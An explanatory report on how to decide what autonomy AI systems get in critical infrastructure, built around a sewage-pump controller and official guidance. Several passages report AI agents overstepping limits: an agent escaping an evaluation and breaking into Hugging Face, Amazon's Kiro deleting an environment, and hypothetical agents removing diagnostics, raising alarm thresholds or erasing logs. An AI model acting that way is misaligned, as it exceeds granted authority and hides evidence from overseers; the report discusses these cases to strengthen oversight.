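# Metrics for granting autonomy to AI systems in critical infrastructure

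## Autonomy in critical infrastructure and the four kinds of measure

Critical infrastructure means the systems that a society cannot lose for long without serious harm, such as power grids, waterworks, railways and telephone networks. In the United States, Presidential Policy Directive 21 applies the term to systems, networks and assets, physical or virtual, whose destruction or incapacitation would significantly affect national security, economic stability, public health or safety. About 80 percent of the owners and operators are private companies, according to OpenMined's *Moving fast doesn't have to break things*, so a firm usually decides what to hand over to an AI system, under whatever rules its regulator sets.

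These services run on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. Engineers often describe a plant with the Purdue model, which divides it into levels. Sensors and motors are at level 0, and the small industrial computers that each regulate a single process are at level 1. Operators supervise the plant using software at levels 2 and 3, and the company's business computers are at levels 4 and 5. A software error at level 1 can flood a street, whereas one at level 5 may produce a wrong invoice.

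An AI system, in the broad sense that regulators use, is software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. How much depends on it varies with what people let it do. In a sewage pumping station, pumps lift sewage from an underground chamber, called the wet well, towards a treatment works. An AI system there might only recommend a pump speed, which an operator can enter or ignore. It might instead send commands that take effect once the operator approves them, or commands that need no approval. Autonomy is authority to carry out a stated set of actions without a person approving each one, so only the last arrangement gives the system autonomy. A system can have autonomy for some actions and not others. For example, a company could let the software change pump speeds but let only its staff operate the emergency overflow gate.

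### The technologies in use

Critical infrastructure has long used autonomous machines. A float switch that starts a pump when the water reaches a set level is autonomous, and so is the conventional automation that succeeded it, in which engineers write rules such as "if the level passes two metres, start the second pump". A larger example is fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR), in which switches along a power line find the damaged stretch, cut it off and feed the remaining customers by another route. The US Department of Energy says FLISR can halve the number of customers an outage affects. Yet T&D World's *75% of Utilities Face 'Higher Operational Risk'* describes a 2026 survey of 141 industry professionals in which only 12 percent of utilities had fully deployed such technology and 52 percent named capital cost as the biggest barrier. S&C Electric, which sells grid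 equipment, commissioned the survey. Even so, the results suggest that cost, and not only distrust of AI, keeps autonomous equipment off the grid.

Predictive machine-learning models learn patterns from past data and produce a forecast or an alarm. Utilities use them to estimate tomorrow's demand or to identify the transformer most likely to fail in a heat wave. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) wrote with seven partner agencies in December 2025, places these models mostly at Purdue levels 0 to 3. A forecast does no harm by itself, but some utilities have connected models to switches. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey et al., 2025), a review from Idaho National Laboratory, describes wildfire monitoring in regions such as California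 in which a high-risk reading from a model can make the system cut power to a line.

A learned controller produces commands instead of forecasts. Developers often train it by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions in a simulator, receives a score for each result, and gradually shifts towards the actions that scored well. Engineers can read a conventional rule to predict what a pump will do, but they have to test a learned controller because nobody wrote its rules. Researchers have studied such controllers for battery dispatch, switching parts of a network in and out, and automatic generation control, which keeps supply matched to demand. Stewart and colleagues warn that a badly trained controller could violate the grid's physical limits, and that training in simulation works only as well as the underlying grid model, which is often poor. One remedy they describe is a hybrid,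 in which a neural network proposes an action and a separate physics-based calculation checks it.

In September 2025, operators were reportedly still cautious about fully autonomous grid optimisation. One counterexample is Entergy Louisiana, whose system uses smart-meter data to predict which transformers are near failure, then dispatches crews or reconfigures the network. By automatically isolating problems and rerouting power, it has reportedly prevented 536 outages and avoided more than 48,000 outage minutes, about 90 minutes per outage. Conventional fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR) equipment also does this without waiting for a person, so it is hard to tell from these totals how much of the benefit comes from AI.

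Agents built on language models are the newest AI systems in critical infrastructure. A large language model generates text in response to text, and an agent connects such a model to other software to carry out a task in several steps. Most of the work is still in business systems, at levels 4 and 5 of the ladder. California's grid operator, CAISO, is piloting an assistant for outage management, where staff have had to sift through free-form outage reports by hand, often under time pressure. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that developers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different outputs, and that the models can fabricate plausible falsehoods. The agencies conclude that operators "almost certainly" should not use them for safety decisions in OT.

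### How far adoption has gone

In April 2026 the consultancy Deloitte surveyed executives at 60 investor-owned US utilities. All of the utilities were piloting or deploying what Deloitte calls traditional AI, 68 percent generative AI, 42 percent physical AI and 38 percent agentic AI, according to T&D World's article *Deloitte*. "Piloting or deploying" includes both one engineer's trial and a system that covers a whole state, and the percentages don't measure how much authority any of these systems has. The most mature uses were inspection, condition monitoring, early fault detection and outage management, where the output typically goes to a person. India appears to be further behind. A think tank's survey of 250 professionals, covered in Down To Earth's *AI adoption in India's power generation sector to rise 65 per cent*, put the share of generation firms with AI in their core operations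 at about 35 percent.

Two surveys from 2026 cover autonomy, but only in the software that guards control networks against intruders. In Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), 5.0 percent of respondents had agentic AI in production for OT cybersecurity and another 16.2 percent were testing it. In Honeywell's benchmark report, which Trend's *Honeywell* summarises, 23 percent reported "autonomous or agentic operation" for threat detection. The gap may be due to the word "autonomous", which also covers a lot of older software, or to differences in who answered. Nozomi and Honeywell both sell OT security products. Neither figure covers the control of physical equipment such as pumps or breakers. Most operators could not supply one that did, since only 11.9 percent of Nozomi's respondents had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could directly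 affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of service.

Robert Lee, who runs the OT security company Dragos, writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that operators are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop. He says some are exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms, but he doesn't say how many. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found that in October 2026 utilities were using AI to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance, but that uneven or unauditable outputs were holding back wider use. AI advice is probably common, and AI autonomy over physical equipment is probably rare but growing, though nobody has published the figures needed to confirm this.

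On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Reports will follow twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). The order defines AI broadly enough to cover both a demand forecast and a pump controller, so the lists will be of limited help unless utilities also state what each system may do without approval. In October, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel petitioned for a similar inquiry. Tong said his office knew that the state's utilities were using AI, but the extent was not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

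### One pump controller, four measures

Suppose a water company replaces the float switches at its sewage pumping station with a learned controller and lets it act alone. The switches let the well fill, then ran a pump at full speed until the well was nearly empty. The controller keeps the water higher and runs the pumps slowly, so each litre has less far to rise and loses less energy to friction in the pipe. After a year the company takes one measurement of each kind. The figures are invented but realistic.

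| Kind of measure | Meaning | Measurement at the station | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Output, cost, speed or labour saved | Electricity per million litres pumped | 81 kWh, down from 92 |
| Safety | How often, and how badly, the system's actions or omissions lead towards physical harm or loss of an essential service | Sewage spills in the year | 0 |
| Predictability | How closely the system's behaviour, including its failures, matches the forecast for the conditions it meets | Share of time the water stays within the band that engineers forecast from simulation (target 95%) | 97% in dry weather, 68% in storms |
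| Observability | How fully and how soon people can know the state and actions of the system and the plant from measurements and records | Share of commands with a complete record within one minute: the command, the sensor readings behind it, the pumps' response | 88% |

This controller has cut the energy bill by 12 percent and spilled nothing, so a finance director would want it in every station by spring. But an engineer on duty during a storm would have seen the pumps race and stop in patterns that the simulation never produced, and might well want the float switches back.

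Both have read their numbers correctly. Part of the trouble is that the annual average obscures how the controller performs in storms. Storms filled only 4 percent of the year's hours, so the share of the whole year spent within the forecast band is 0.96 × 97 + 0.04 × 68, or 95.8 percent, which beats the target. Anyone who sees only that figure will think the controller behaves as expected. The spill count is also weaker evidence than it looks. If spills occur at random and average one every two years, the chance of a year without any is e^(−0.5), about 61 percent, so a controller with that spill rate would more likely than not have no spills in its first year.

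The good number and the bad one are also physically linked, because higher water in the well saves energy but leaves less room for a sudden inflow. Some of the company's 12 percent saving may come from giving up margin that it needs in a storm.

Its engineers would look for the answer in the logs, but 12 percent of the commands lack a complete record, so they may not be able to tell a faulty level sensor from a flaw in the controller or a sensible response to an unusual inflow. The gaps also make the other measurements less reliable. If the water came within a few centimetres of the street and no instrument recorded it, the year would look as safe as one in which that never happened. Such gaps are common. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why. Lee says that many industrial plants collect too little OT data to find the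 cause of an incident, even when no AI is involved. His company sells the monitoring that would fill this gap, which is a reason for some caution about his remedy, but less about his account of the problem.

### Which measures should decide

Safety, predictability and observability are the assurance measures. The water company could combine them with productivity in a single score, in which case a large enough energy saving would offset erratic pumping in storms. Or it could set a minimum for each assurance measure, refuse autonomy to any controller that falls short, and use the energy figures only to choose among those that pass. Which measures should decide whether a system receives autonomy, and which should only help to choose between systems that qualify?

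Minimums are easiest to justify where a mistake is serious and hard to reverse. Stewart and colleagues accept more automation for a customer's energy report than for the equipment that protects a power line. They think that equipment may need manual operation and a fallback (a non-AI control or safe state to which the plant can return). Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) has utilities sort possible uses by consequence, from low to highest, and by how ready the technology is, before they choose one.

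Minimums can also do harm by delaying deployment, however, and people who stress this are right to ask who bears that harm. Float switches fail too, and if the learned controller would spill less than they do, each extra month of testing means more sewage in the street. Stewart and colleagues devote a chapter to the repercussions of leaving AI out or limiting it. The objection is strongest when the delayed benefit is itself a safety benefit, such as fewer outages, and much weaker when it is a smaller electricity bill. Much of the disagreement about AI in infrastructure is about which of these a given project offers.

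Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that such matters should be settled now because AI adoption in US critical infrastructure is outpacing the ability to guard against its risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats that they still struggle with. They also expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would leave fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course. If so, an operator who grants autonomy first and measures later may find that the staff who could run the station by hand have gone. They also write that an AI failure at a bank might mean a needless fraud alert, while one in a utility's control system might cut off power or water. This comparison is less convincing because it sets a mild failure against a severe one, and a bad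 demand forecast at a utility can be mild too. The contrast does hold for systems that control equipment, which is a reason to watch the grant of authority more closely than the spread of AI.

RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure*, a project with the UK's AI Security Institute, starts from the complaint heard in New York and Connecticut that few people can see where operators have deployed AI or how dependent on it they have become. The researchers are building a monitoring framework from detailed evidence on energy and water, with further analysis of food and telecommunications. The framework separates how exposed a sector is to AI, where fragility comes from, and how mature the safeguards are. One company's records could show some of the fragilities on their list, such as the loss of manual skills, but not dependence on a few vendors.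 Every water company in a region could find its pump controller acceptable on all four kinds of measure and not know that its neighbours had bought the same product, so a regulator would have to collect that information.

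## Defining what the system may do and under which conditions

It makes more sense to grant an AI system autonomy separately for each function, meaning one kind of action on particular equipment, than for the system as a whole. At a pumping station, the same software might forecast tomorrow's sewage flow, change the speed of a pump, and open a bypass valve that lets raw sewage run into the river. A bad forecast wastes a worker's shift, while a valve opened by mistake can pollute the river for days. A company that approves the whole system has approved all three functions, and one that rejects it loses even the forecasts.

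*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) argues that claims of trust have to scale with what a system can change and how hard the change is to undo. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, takes his examples from scientific computing, where one assistant may only summarise logs while another holds credentials to alter a simulation and submit jobs. Both could run on the same model, so a good test score for that model isn't enough to decide what each assistant may do. Some OT devices now come with AI built in, but buying one shouldn't in itself give the AI authority to act. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to specify when they can switch individual AI features on or off.

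### Actions and the equipment they reach

The work starts with a list of every command the system can issue, in words an operator would use. The list would include "Change the speed of pump 2" but not "Optimise energy use", which could cover almost anything.

The list should include actions on alarms, limits and records, which are easy to forget because they move no machinery. DeBardeleben imagines an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could loosen a numerical tolerance or remove the diagnostic that revealed the failure, and the job would then finish with the evidence gone. A pump controller that can raise its own high-water alarm threshold could hide a problem in the same way. He also warns that some failures appear only after many small decisions, so the system needs a limit on the total change in pump speed in an hour as well as on each change.

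For each action, the engineers record the equipment it reaches. The Purdue levels help with this, because software at a lower level generally has fewer devices and people between it and a motor. CISA and ASD's ACSC give examples of AI uses at each level. Some controllers at level 1 run small pre-trained models that balance loads or maintain a known safe state. At level 2, models search supervisory data for early signs of faulty equipment, and at level 3 they predict maintenance needs from the site's stored records. Uses at levels 4 and 5 include business workflows and analysis of exported plant data.

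But the level where software runs does not always show whether it can affect equipment. A forecasting program on a business computer at level 4 affects the pumps if it writes their schedule automatically, while a model at level 1 that only flags a worn bearing does not change how any equipment runs. Engineers therefore need to record both the level where the software runs and the lowest level at which its output changes something without a person stepping in. The second matters more for authority. The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the OT network and give the AI system no standing connection back into it, so that a forecast can reach a pump only through a person.

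Which equipment a capable agent can reach also depends on how well the barriers hold. DeBardeleben recounts how, in July 2026, an OpenAI agent under evaluation escaped its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 actions, which the agent took without a person directing each step. A language-model agent with network access might do the same, unlike a small model trained to choose pump speeds, so engineers should count equipment behind a weak barrier as within the agent's reach.

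### Consequence, reversibility and time to harm

The worst credible consequence is the worst outcome that engineers cannot rule out if the system takes the action at the wrong moment and nobody notices. In ruling out outcomes, they can rely on a protection layer, an independent device or procedure that prevents harm when the controller fails, but only if the AI system cannot alter it. People can disagree about what is credible, and a company that wants the energy savings will be tempted to dismiss severe outcomes as far-fetched. Recording the reason for each dismissal at least lets a reviewer check it.

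Doing nothing also needs a rating. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) point out in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that an AI system may fail to act when it should, as well as act when it shouldn't. In conditions it has never encountered, it may repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. At the pumping station, leaving the bypass valve shut while the well overflows into the street could be worse than opening it too soon.

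Engineers should assess whether both a command and its effects can be reversed, and record how long the reversal takes. An operator can shut a sewage valve in a minute, but that does not remove the sewage already in the river. Software staff tend to call anything with a backup reversible, even though restoring the backup may take half a day.

Time to harm is the time between a wrong action and damage that can no longer be prevented. Suppose the wet well has a floor area of 40 square metres and overflows when the water rises two metres above its usual level, which leaves 80 cubic metres of spare capacity. If the controller wrongly stops the pumps in dry weather, when 40 litres arrive each second, the well overflows after 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. In a storm that brings 200 litres a second, it overflows in less than seven minutes.

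Now suppose the controller keeps the water half a metre higher to save energy. The spare room shrinks to 60 cubic metres, and the times fall to 25 minutes and five. The energy-saving choice has shortened the time to harm of every later mistake with the pumps, so engineers can't rate each action as though the others did not exist. (How much of that time a person could actually use is a separate calculation.)

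### The operating envelope and the fallback

The operating envelope is the stated range of conditions within which the company has tested the system and lets it act. Instruments must be able to check each condition, so an envelope might specify "inflow below 120 litres a second, both level sensors within five centimetres of each other, both pumps available", but not "normal weather". Something other than the AI system should do the checking, because a system that misreads the inflow will also be wrong about whether it is inside its envelope.

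A narrow envelope may preserve most of a system's benefit. Storms accounted for only 4 percent of the hours in the pumping station's year, so leaving them to the float switches would give up about 4 percent of the energy savings if those savings had accrued evenly. The true loss would probably be larger because pumps work hardest in storms, but the company would still keep most of the savings and avoid the conditions in which the controller was least predictable.

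However, an envelope only keeps the system out of conditions that engineers know to be dangerous. Sharma and Pursiainen object to full autonomy mainly because AI systems handle variation that resembles their training data, while the worst infrastructure crises arise from cascading failures and surprises that nobody modelled. Two level sensors can agree on a wrong reading because the same layer of grease has fouled both. Only independent protection helps with dangers that engineers did not foresee.

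When conditions leave the envelope, the plant needs a fallback. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and mechanisms that revert to traditional automation or manual control. At the station, the fallback is the old float switches. The company has to maintain them and test them with the well at the level where the controller would leave it. That level may be half a metre higher than the switches have ever had to handle at the start of a storm. If the fallback is a person, they need regular practice running the station by hand.

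### Four modes of oversight

With those entries filled in, the company can decide how closely people should oversee each action. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four modes.

In full automation, or "human out of the loop", the system acts within predefined safety constraints, with a fallback, and people do not routinely intervene. This mode is recommended for routine operation and for physical stabilisation that is too fast for people, such as balancing a grid's load within milliseconds. With a human on the loop, the system still acts on its own, but a supervisor watches and can interrupt it or take over. This suits predictive maintenance and steady operation, where the system is stable but might misread an anomaly.

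With a human in the loop, the system cannot proceed until a person approves. The paper assigns this mode to high-consequence decisions, including restoring service and reconfiguring a network. With a human in command, people set the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds, and the AI system works only within them. The paper assigns this mode to large infrastructure failures or cyber-warfare, where the trade-offs call for political, legal and ethical accountability.

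Full automation and a human on the loop both involve autonomy, while a human in the loop does not. Human in command is harder to classify, because someone has to set goals and limits before the crisis whichever mode applies. Sharma and Pursiainen partly allow for this, since they call the modes complementary and expect one system to run several at once or switch between them.

Their criteria for choosing include task complexity, risk, the consequences of error, response time and the operator's mental workload, but they give no weights, and the criteria can conflict. For example, the decision to stop a cascading blackout has serious consequences, which favours requiring approval, but it must be made too quickly to wait for approval. They favour full automation in this case, provided that design and safeguards assure safety. They offer no measurements to support that judgement or their claim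 that service restoration needs approval.

Some actions on a power grid must happen faster than a person can approve them. One cycle of a 50-hertz grid lasts 20 milliseconds, and a person needs about 250 just to press a button when a light comes on. These actions must be automated, but not necessarily by an AI system. Conventional protective relays have disconnected faulty lines at such speeds for decades. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them and that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of operational technology, so they advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. A learned controller that works in milliseconds should have to outperform the conventional device, which should preferably stay in place as a backup.

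The claim about restoration is weaker because "service restoration" covers two different actions, which makes it too broad a category to have a single mode. Approval is worth the delay when the person can learn something that the system can't. FLISR equipment already reconnects customers on undamaged stretches of line automatically. If 2,000 such customers wait ten minutes for an operator's approval, they lose 20,000 customer-minutes of supply, and an operator who sees only the data that the switches used adds little by approving. Before power is restored to the damaged stretch, however, a dispatcher can find out by radio whether a repair worker is still touching the line, which sensors may not show.

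### Three actions of one system

The water company's completed authority table might look like this, again with invented but realistic figures. A setpoint is the target a conventional controller is meant to hold, here a pump speed.

| | Forecast demand (tomorrow's inflow) | Change a pump setpoint | Open the bypass valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment reached | None; output goes to a screen at level 3 | Pumps, through their level 1 controller | Valve at level 0 |
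| Worst credible consequence | Badly planned shift | Sewage in the street | Raw sewage in the river |
| Reversible? | Yes, with a new forecast | Yes, until the well overflows | Valve yes, pollution no |
| Time to harm | Hours | 25 minutes in dry weather, 8 at the edge of the envelope | Almost none |
| Operating envelope | Complete rain and flow data | Inflow below 120 litres a second, sensors agree, both pumps available | Well nearly full, both pumps at full speed |
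| Fallback | Average for the season | Float switches | Staff at the valve; separate float mechanism |
| Oversight mode | Full automation | Human on the loop | Human in the loop |

The forecast can run unattended because it does not control any equipment. If someone later connects it to the pump schedule to save staff from entering data by hand, its entry in the table is no longer valid, and the company has to reassess the forecast as a system that acts on the pumps.

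The pump setpoint is the most debatable entry. For robots that inspect water infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen want approval wherever a decision to intervene affects safety or continuity of service. Applied literally to pumps, that rule would require approval for every change of speed, which float switches have always made without human help. The envelope makes it defensible to require only supervision. But a supervisor is useful only if eight minutes is enough time to notice and correct a mistake, and the company has to establish that before relying on one.

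Requiring approval to open the valve seems sensible, since a wrong opening does immediate, irreversible damage. In a storm, however, the street may flood before anyone answers the request. The company could let the AI system open the valve without approval, but a cheaper solution is a float mechanism, outside the software's control, that opens it at the last safe level. The AI system can then request an earlier opening when it predicts trouble, and the operator has time to consider whether to release sewage into the river. If the system's requests prove reliable over several winters, the company could give it more authority.

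### When permissions exceed the intended authority

A company can fill in such a table correctly and still give the software more power than the table allows. In February 2026 the Financial Times linked an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, to Amazon's own AI coding agent, Kiro. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said engineers let Kiro make changes in mid-December 2025, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention.

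Amazon responded in a public post that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

Much of this account is undisputed. An Amazon spokesperson confirmed the outage to Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh of Reuters, and said that it affected one cost-management service in one region of mainland China. Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro was involved, though it called the involvement a coincidence. The reports that the outage lasted 13 hours and involved a deletion come from anonymous sources. Amazon's post calls the interruption "brief" without giving a duration, and doesn't mention a deletion. The only source for the misconfigured role is Amazon, which sells Kiro.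 The postmortem that might settle the matter was internal, according to The Decoder.

Amazon also called the report of a second AWS outage "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute is more about which division had the outage than whether there was one. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents about a "trend of incidents" had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor until someone removed the reference. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it. The documents are a reason for some caution about Amazon's general assurances, but they don't establish what happened in December.

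Both accounts of the December outage can be true. The agent may have chosen a drastic remedy that it could carry out only because somebody had given it the wrong role. Deleting an environment should have needed separate approval if the press account is right, and somebody should have compared the role's permissions with the job if Amazon's is. Amazon told The Stack that this was "not an AI autonomy issue", which makes sense only if autonomy means how the product behaves by default. If it means authority to act without approval, the broad role gave Kiro autonomy that nobody had decided to grant.

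Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but companies often give people wider permissions than they need and trust them to hold back. DeBardeleben explains that a human operator knows a bad decision could damage their future, while an AI system has no such stake. One could object that an autopilot has no stake either, and that the law deals with this by holding companies liable. He accepts much of this objection, but replies that liability has to take the form of controls before the action, because otherwise it mostly amounts to a postmortem.

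Such controls were apparently missing at AWS. Financial Express' *Amazon’s AI tool took independent actions, triggered multiple AWS outages, says report* cites employees who said that AI tools often received permissions similar to those of human operators, and that the engineers involved did not need the second approval normally required for changes. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack noted that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for an agent. DeBardeleben's principle is that the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver, so a second copy of the same agent would be a poor reviewer.

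The outage took away a tool for viewing cloud bills, so it is weak evidence about physical harm, but its lesson about permissions also applies to a pumping station. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that logs record the AI system under an identity distinct from any ordinary user or machine. Giving the controller a separate account makes that possible and lets the company restrict it to the actions in the table. The controller's account could then write only pump setpoints, and only an operator's account could operate the valve. Engineers can check this on a test system by logging in as the controller and trying to open the valve.

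## What laws and official guidance require

A company can limit its controller to the actions in its authority table and still break the law, because regulators may require records, tests or supervision that the table leaves out. The company needs to know these requirements before it weighs energy savings against erratic pumping in storms, because they apply however large the savings are. Most official documents about AI in control rooms are voluntary. The main duties in the EU's AI Act, the most detailed binding text, won't apply to infrastructure until December 2027.

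### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, reserves its heaviest duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that serve as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the Act, a safety component either performs a safety function or would endanger people or property if it failed.

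It is unclear whether this covers a pump controller. A failed controller could flood a street, which fits the second half of the definition. But one of the Act's recitals (introductory passages that guide interpretation but are not binding) describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. Its examples include systems that monitor water pressure. Pumps need a controller of some kind, so on this reading a learned controller that replaces the float switches might fall outside the high-risk class, while an AI alarm that only monitors the water level would not. A sewage station also doesn't supply water in the ordinary sense, so a drinking-water company would have a harder time arguing that it was exempt. The same recital excludes AI used only for cybersecurity, the one area in which operators were asked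 about autonomy in the 2026 surveys.

For systems that qualify, the Act divides duties between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and bring it to a safe stop. The provider must also ensure that the system logs events automatically and has an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must state the accuracy in the instructions. The deployer must follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it runs, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. A water company that trained its own controller would have both sets of duties.

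The Act's oversight duty does not require a person to approve each action, so it allows some autonomy. For example, a controller that changes pump speeds while a supervisor watches could comply. Full automation is harder to reconcile with the Act, because a person must be able to notice problems and stop the system.

The infrastructure duties were due to start in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, in effect since 27 July 2026, delayed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, including infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A main argument for the delay was that the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready. That is a fair point, since a company can hardly prove that its accuracy is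 "appropriate" without knowing what the term requires. But the Act as adopted also exempts most systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so a company that installs a controller in November 2027 may have a reason not to make major improvements to it.

### Binding rules in the United States

A US operator's duties depend heavily on its sector. Help Net Security's *The checklist problem behind critical infrastructure cyber safety* (2026) describes a George Mason University study of 292 policy documents issued between 2000 and 2025. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission holds dam owners to hard engineering requirements, and an earlier Transportation Security Administration directive required railways to segment their networks. Operators under general cyber policy mainly have to keep a plan on file. The study covers cybersecurity, not AI,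 but such rules still apply when an operator replaces ordinary control software with a learned model. New York's binding order on AI requires its utilities only to report what AI they use.

The study also gives reasons not to treat compliance as proof of safety. Of the eight recovery obligations it identified for systems that control physical processes, seven amounted to notifying the government of a failure. The policies don't address whether the plant can reach a safe state by itself, which for an AI controller is the question of whether the fallback works. Self-reported compliance is even weaker evidence of safety. In a 2025 survey of defence contractors, 69 percent claimed to meet a federal security standard, but only 30 percent passed a verified assessment.

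Some controls that satisfied the rules created new hazards. In 2023, restrictive account lockouts kept operators out of building-control devices during emergencies. Encryption has delayed some real-time safety functions beyond their limits, which are under 100 milliseconds. A water company that gives its controller a separate account should therefore find out what the pumps do if a security rule locks that account during a storm.

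### The joint guidance on operational technology

The guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC published with their partners on 3 December 2025 is the closest thing to a rulebook for AI in control rooms. The agencies state that it imposes no requirements and overrides no existing legal obligation, so an operator can't use it as an excuse for failing to meet one.

The guidance's firmest advice is not to use language models to make safety decisions. "Safety" here means physical safety, which engineers call functional safety and which has its own standards. The agencies doubt that AI is reliable enough to make critical decisions independently in industrial settings. Keeping a person in charge does not fully address this concern, because a model's false output can mislead that person. For example, an operator who asks a language model whether the well can take another hour of rain, and believes the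 answer, has let the model influence a safety decision.

The agencies give softer advice on other kinds of AI, which is to "limit" active control without a person in the loop rather than ban it. Where AI does update control logic, they want intervention points where safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the state of the plant bring in a person. At the pumping station, the controller could change speeds on its own while both level sensors agree and call an operator when they diverge. This seems the right reading of "limit" for a small learned controller, although a cautious regulator could read it more strictly.

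The agencies leave operators to decide how far performance must fall, and for how long, before the plant returns to non-AI control. The document's only performance targets are in a fictional example about generator maintenance. The agencies also advise staff to add instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI system to their existing procedures for accidents and cyberattacks.

The agencies want an inventory of AI components and the equipment that relies on them, with a log of each one's inputs and outputs. Their example of an audit trail covers all of the system's operating data, with timestamps. The pumping station falls short of that standard because 12 percent of its commands lack a complete record.

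Before testing an AI system, the company should ask whether an established technology, such as float switches, already meets its need. This puts the burden of proof on those who favor the newer system. Tests should begin on equipment built for testing and move to more realistic set-ups, including real control hardware connected to a simulated plant, before the system enters live operation.

The agencies write that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT, and that it is an open question whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are adequate for OT. An operator could follow every recommendation and still have no recognised standard for certifying its controller.

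### The guidance on agents

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five other cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It deals mainly with agents built on language models in IT environments, and refers readers to the December guidance for governance in operational technology (OT). It still matters to a water company, because an agent in the office may have an unintended connection to the plant.

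The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Organisations should deploy agents in phases, with more access and independence at each one, and use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce an agent's scope. An agent approved for low-risk work should not be able to move into riskier work on its own. People must decide which actions need approval, because an agent classifying its own actions might label a risky one as routine.

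The agencies say that high-impact actions, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records, need a person's approval first. They also want any request to delete logs held until a person has reviewed it. In one of their scenarios, somebody asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both, and this may erase evidence of an intrusion.

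ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and add human approval only when the stakes are high. This recommendation is less convincing than the others because copies of one agent are poor at checking each other. It makes more sense if the agents use different models and different data, or if one of the checks is an ordinary rule.

The conclusion says organisations should plan deployments by putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. In the meantime, they should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. The agencies are therefore arguing that nobody can yet measure the risks well enough to weigh them against efficiency, not that efficiency must always come second.

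They support this by criticizing current evaluations, whose results can change after a minor rewording and only partly reflect real conditions. Agents may also behave differently during tests. Two months after publication, an agent escaped an OpenAI evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, which strengthened the case for this caution, at least for capable agents with network access.

The agencies' advice allows deployment to continue, because its phased approach lets an organisation widen an agent's authority as its own evidence improves. However, people worried about the harm from delay can fairly object that the agencies set no test for maturity and no date for revisiting their advice, so a temporary priority could become permanent. Their objection would be stronger if a regulator turned the advice into a rule and left out the word "until", which marks the priority as temporary.

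### NIST's unfinished profile

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) may eventually supply some of the missing detail. On 7 April 2026 Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, announced a profile that will apply NIST's general framework for managing AI risk to critical infrastructure. They list four stringent requirements that it will address:

- deterministic behaviour, in which the same input always produces the same output
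- explainability, meaning that people can find out why the system produced a given output
- graceful degradation, in which performance declines gradually when conditions worsen
- fail-safe operation, in which a failure leaves the plant in a safe state

Determinism is the easiest of these to misread. A learned pump controller can be deterministic and still surprise its engineers in a storm, because they have never seen how it responds to those conditions. Determinism makes a failure easier to reproduce, but it doesn't let engineers predict what the controller will do with inputs they haven't tested.

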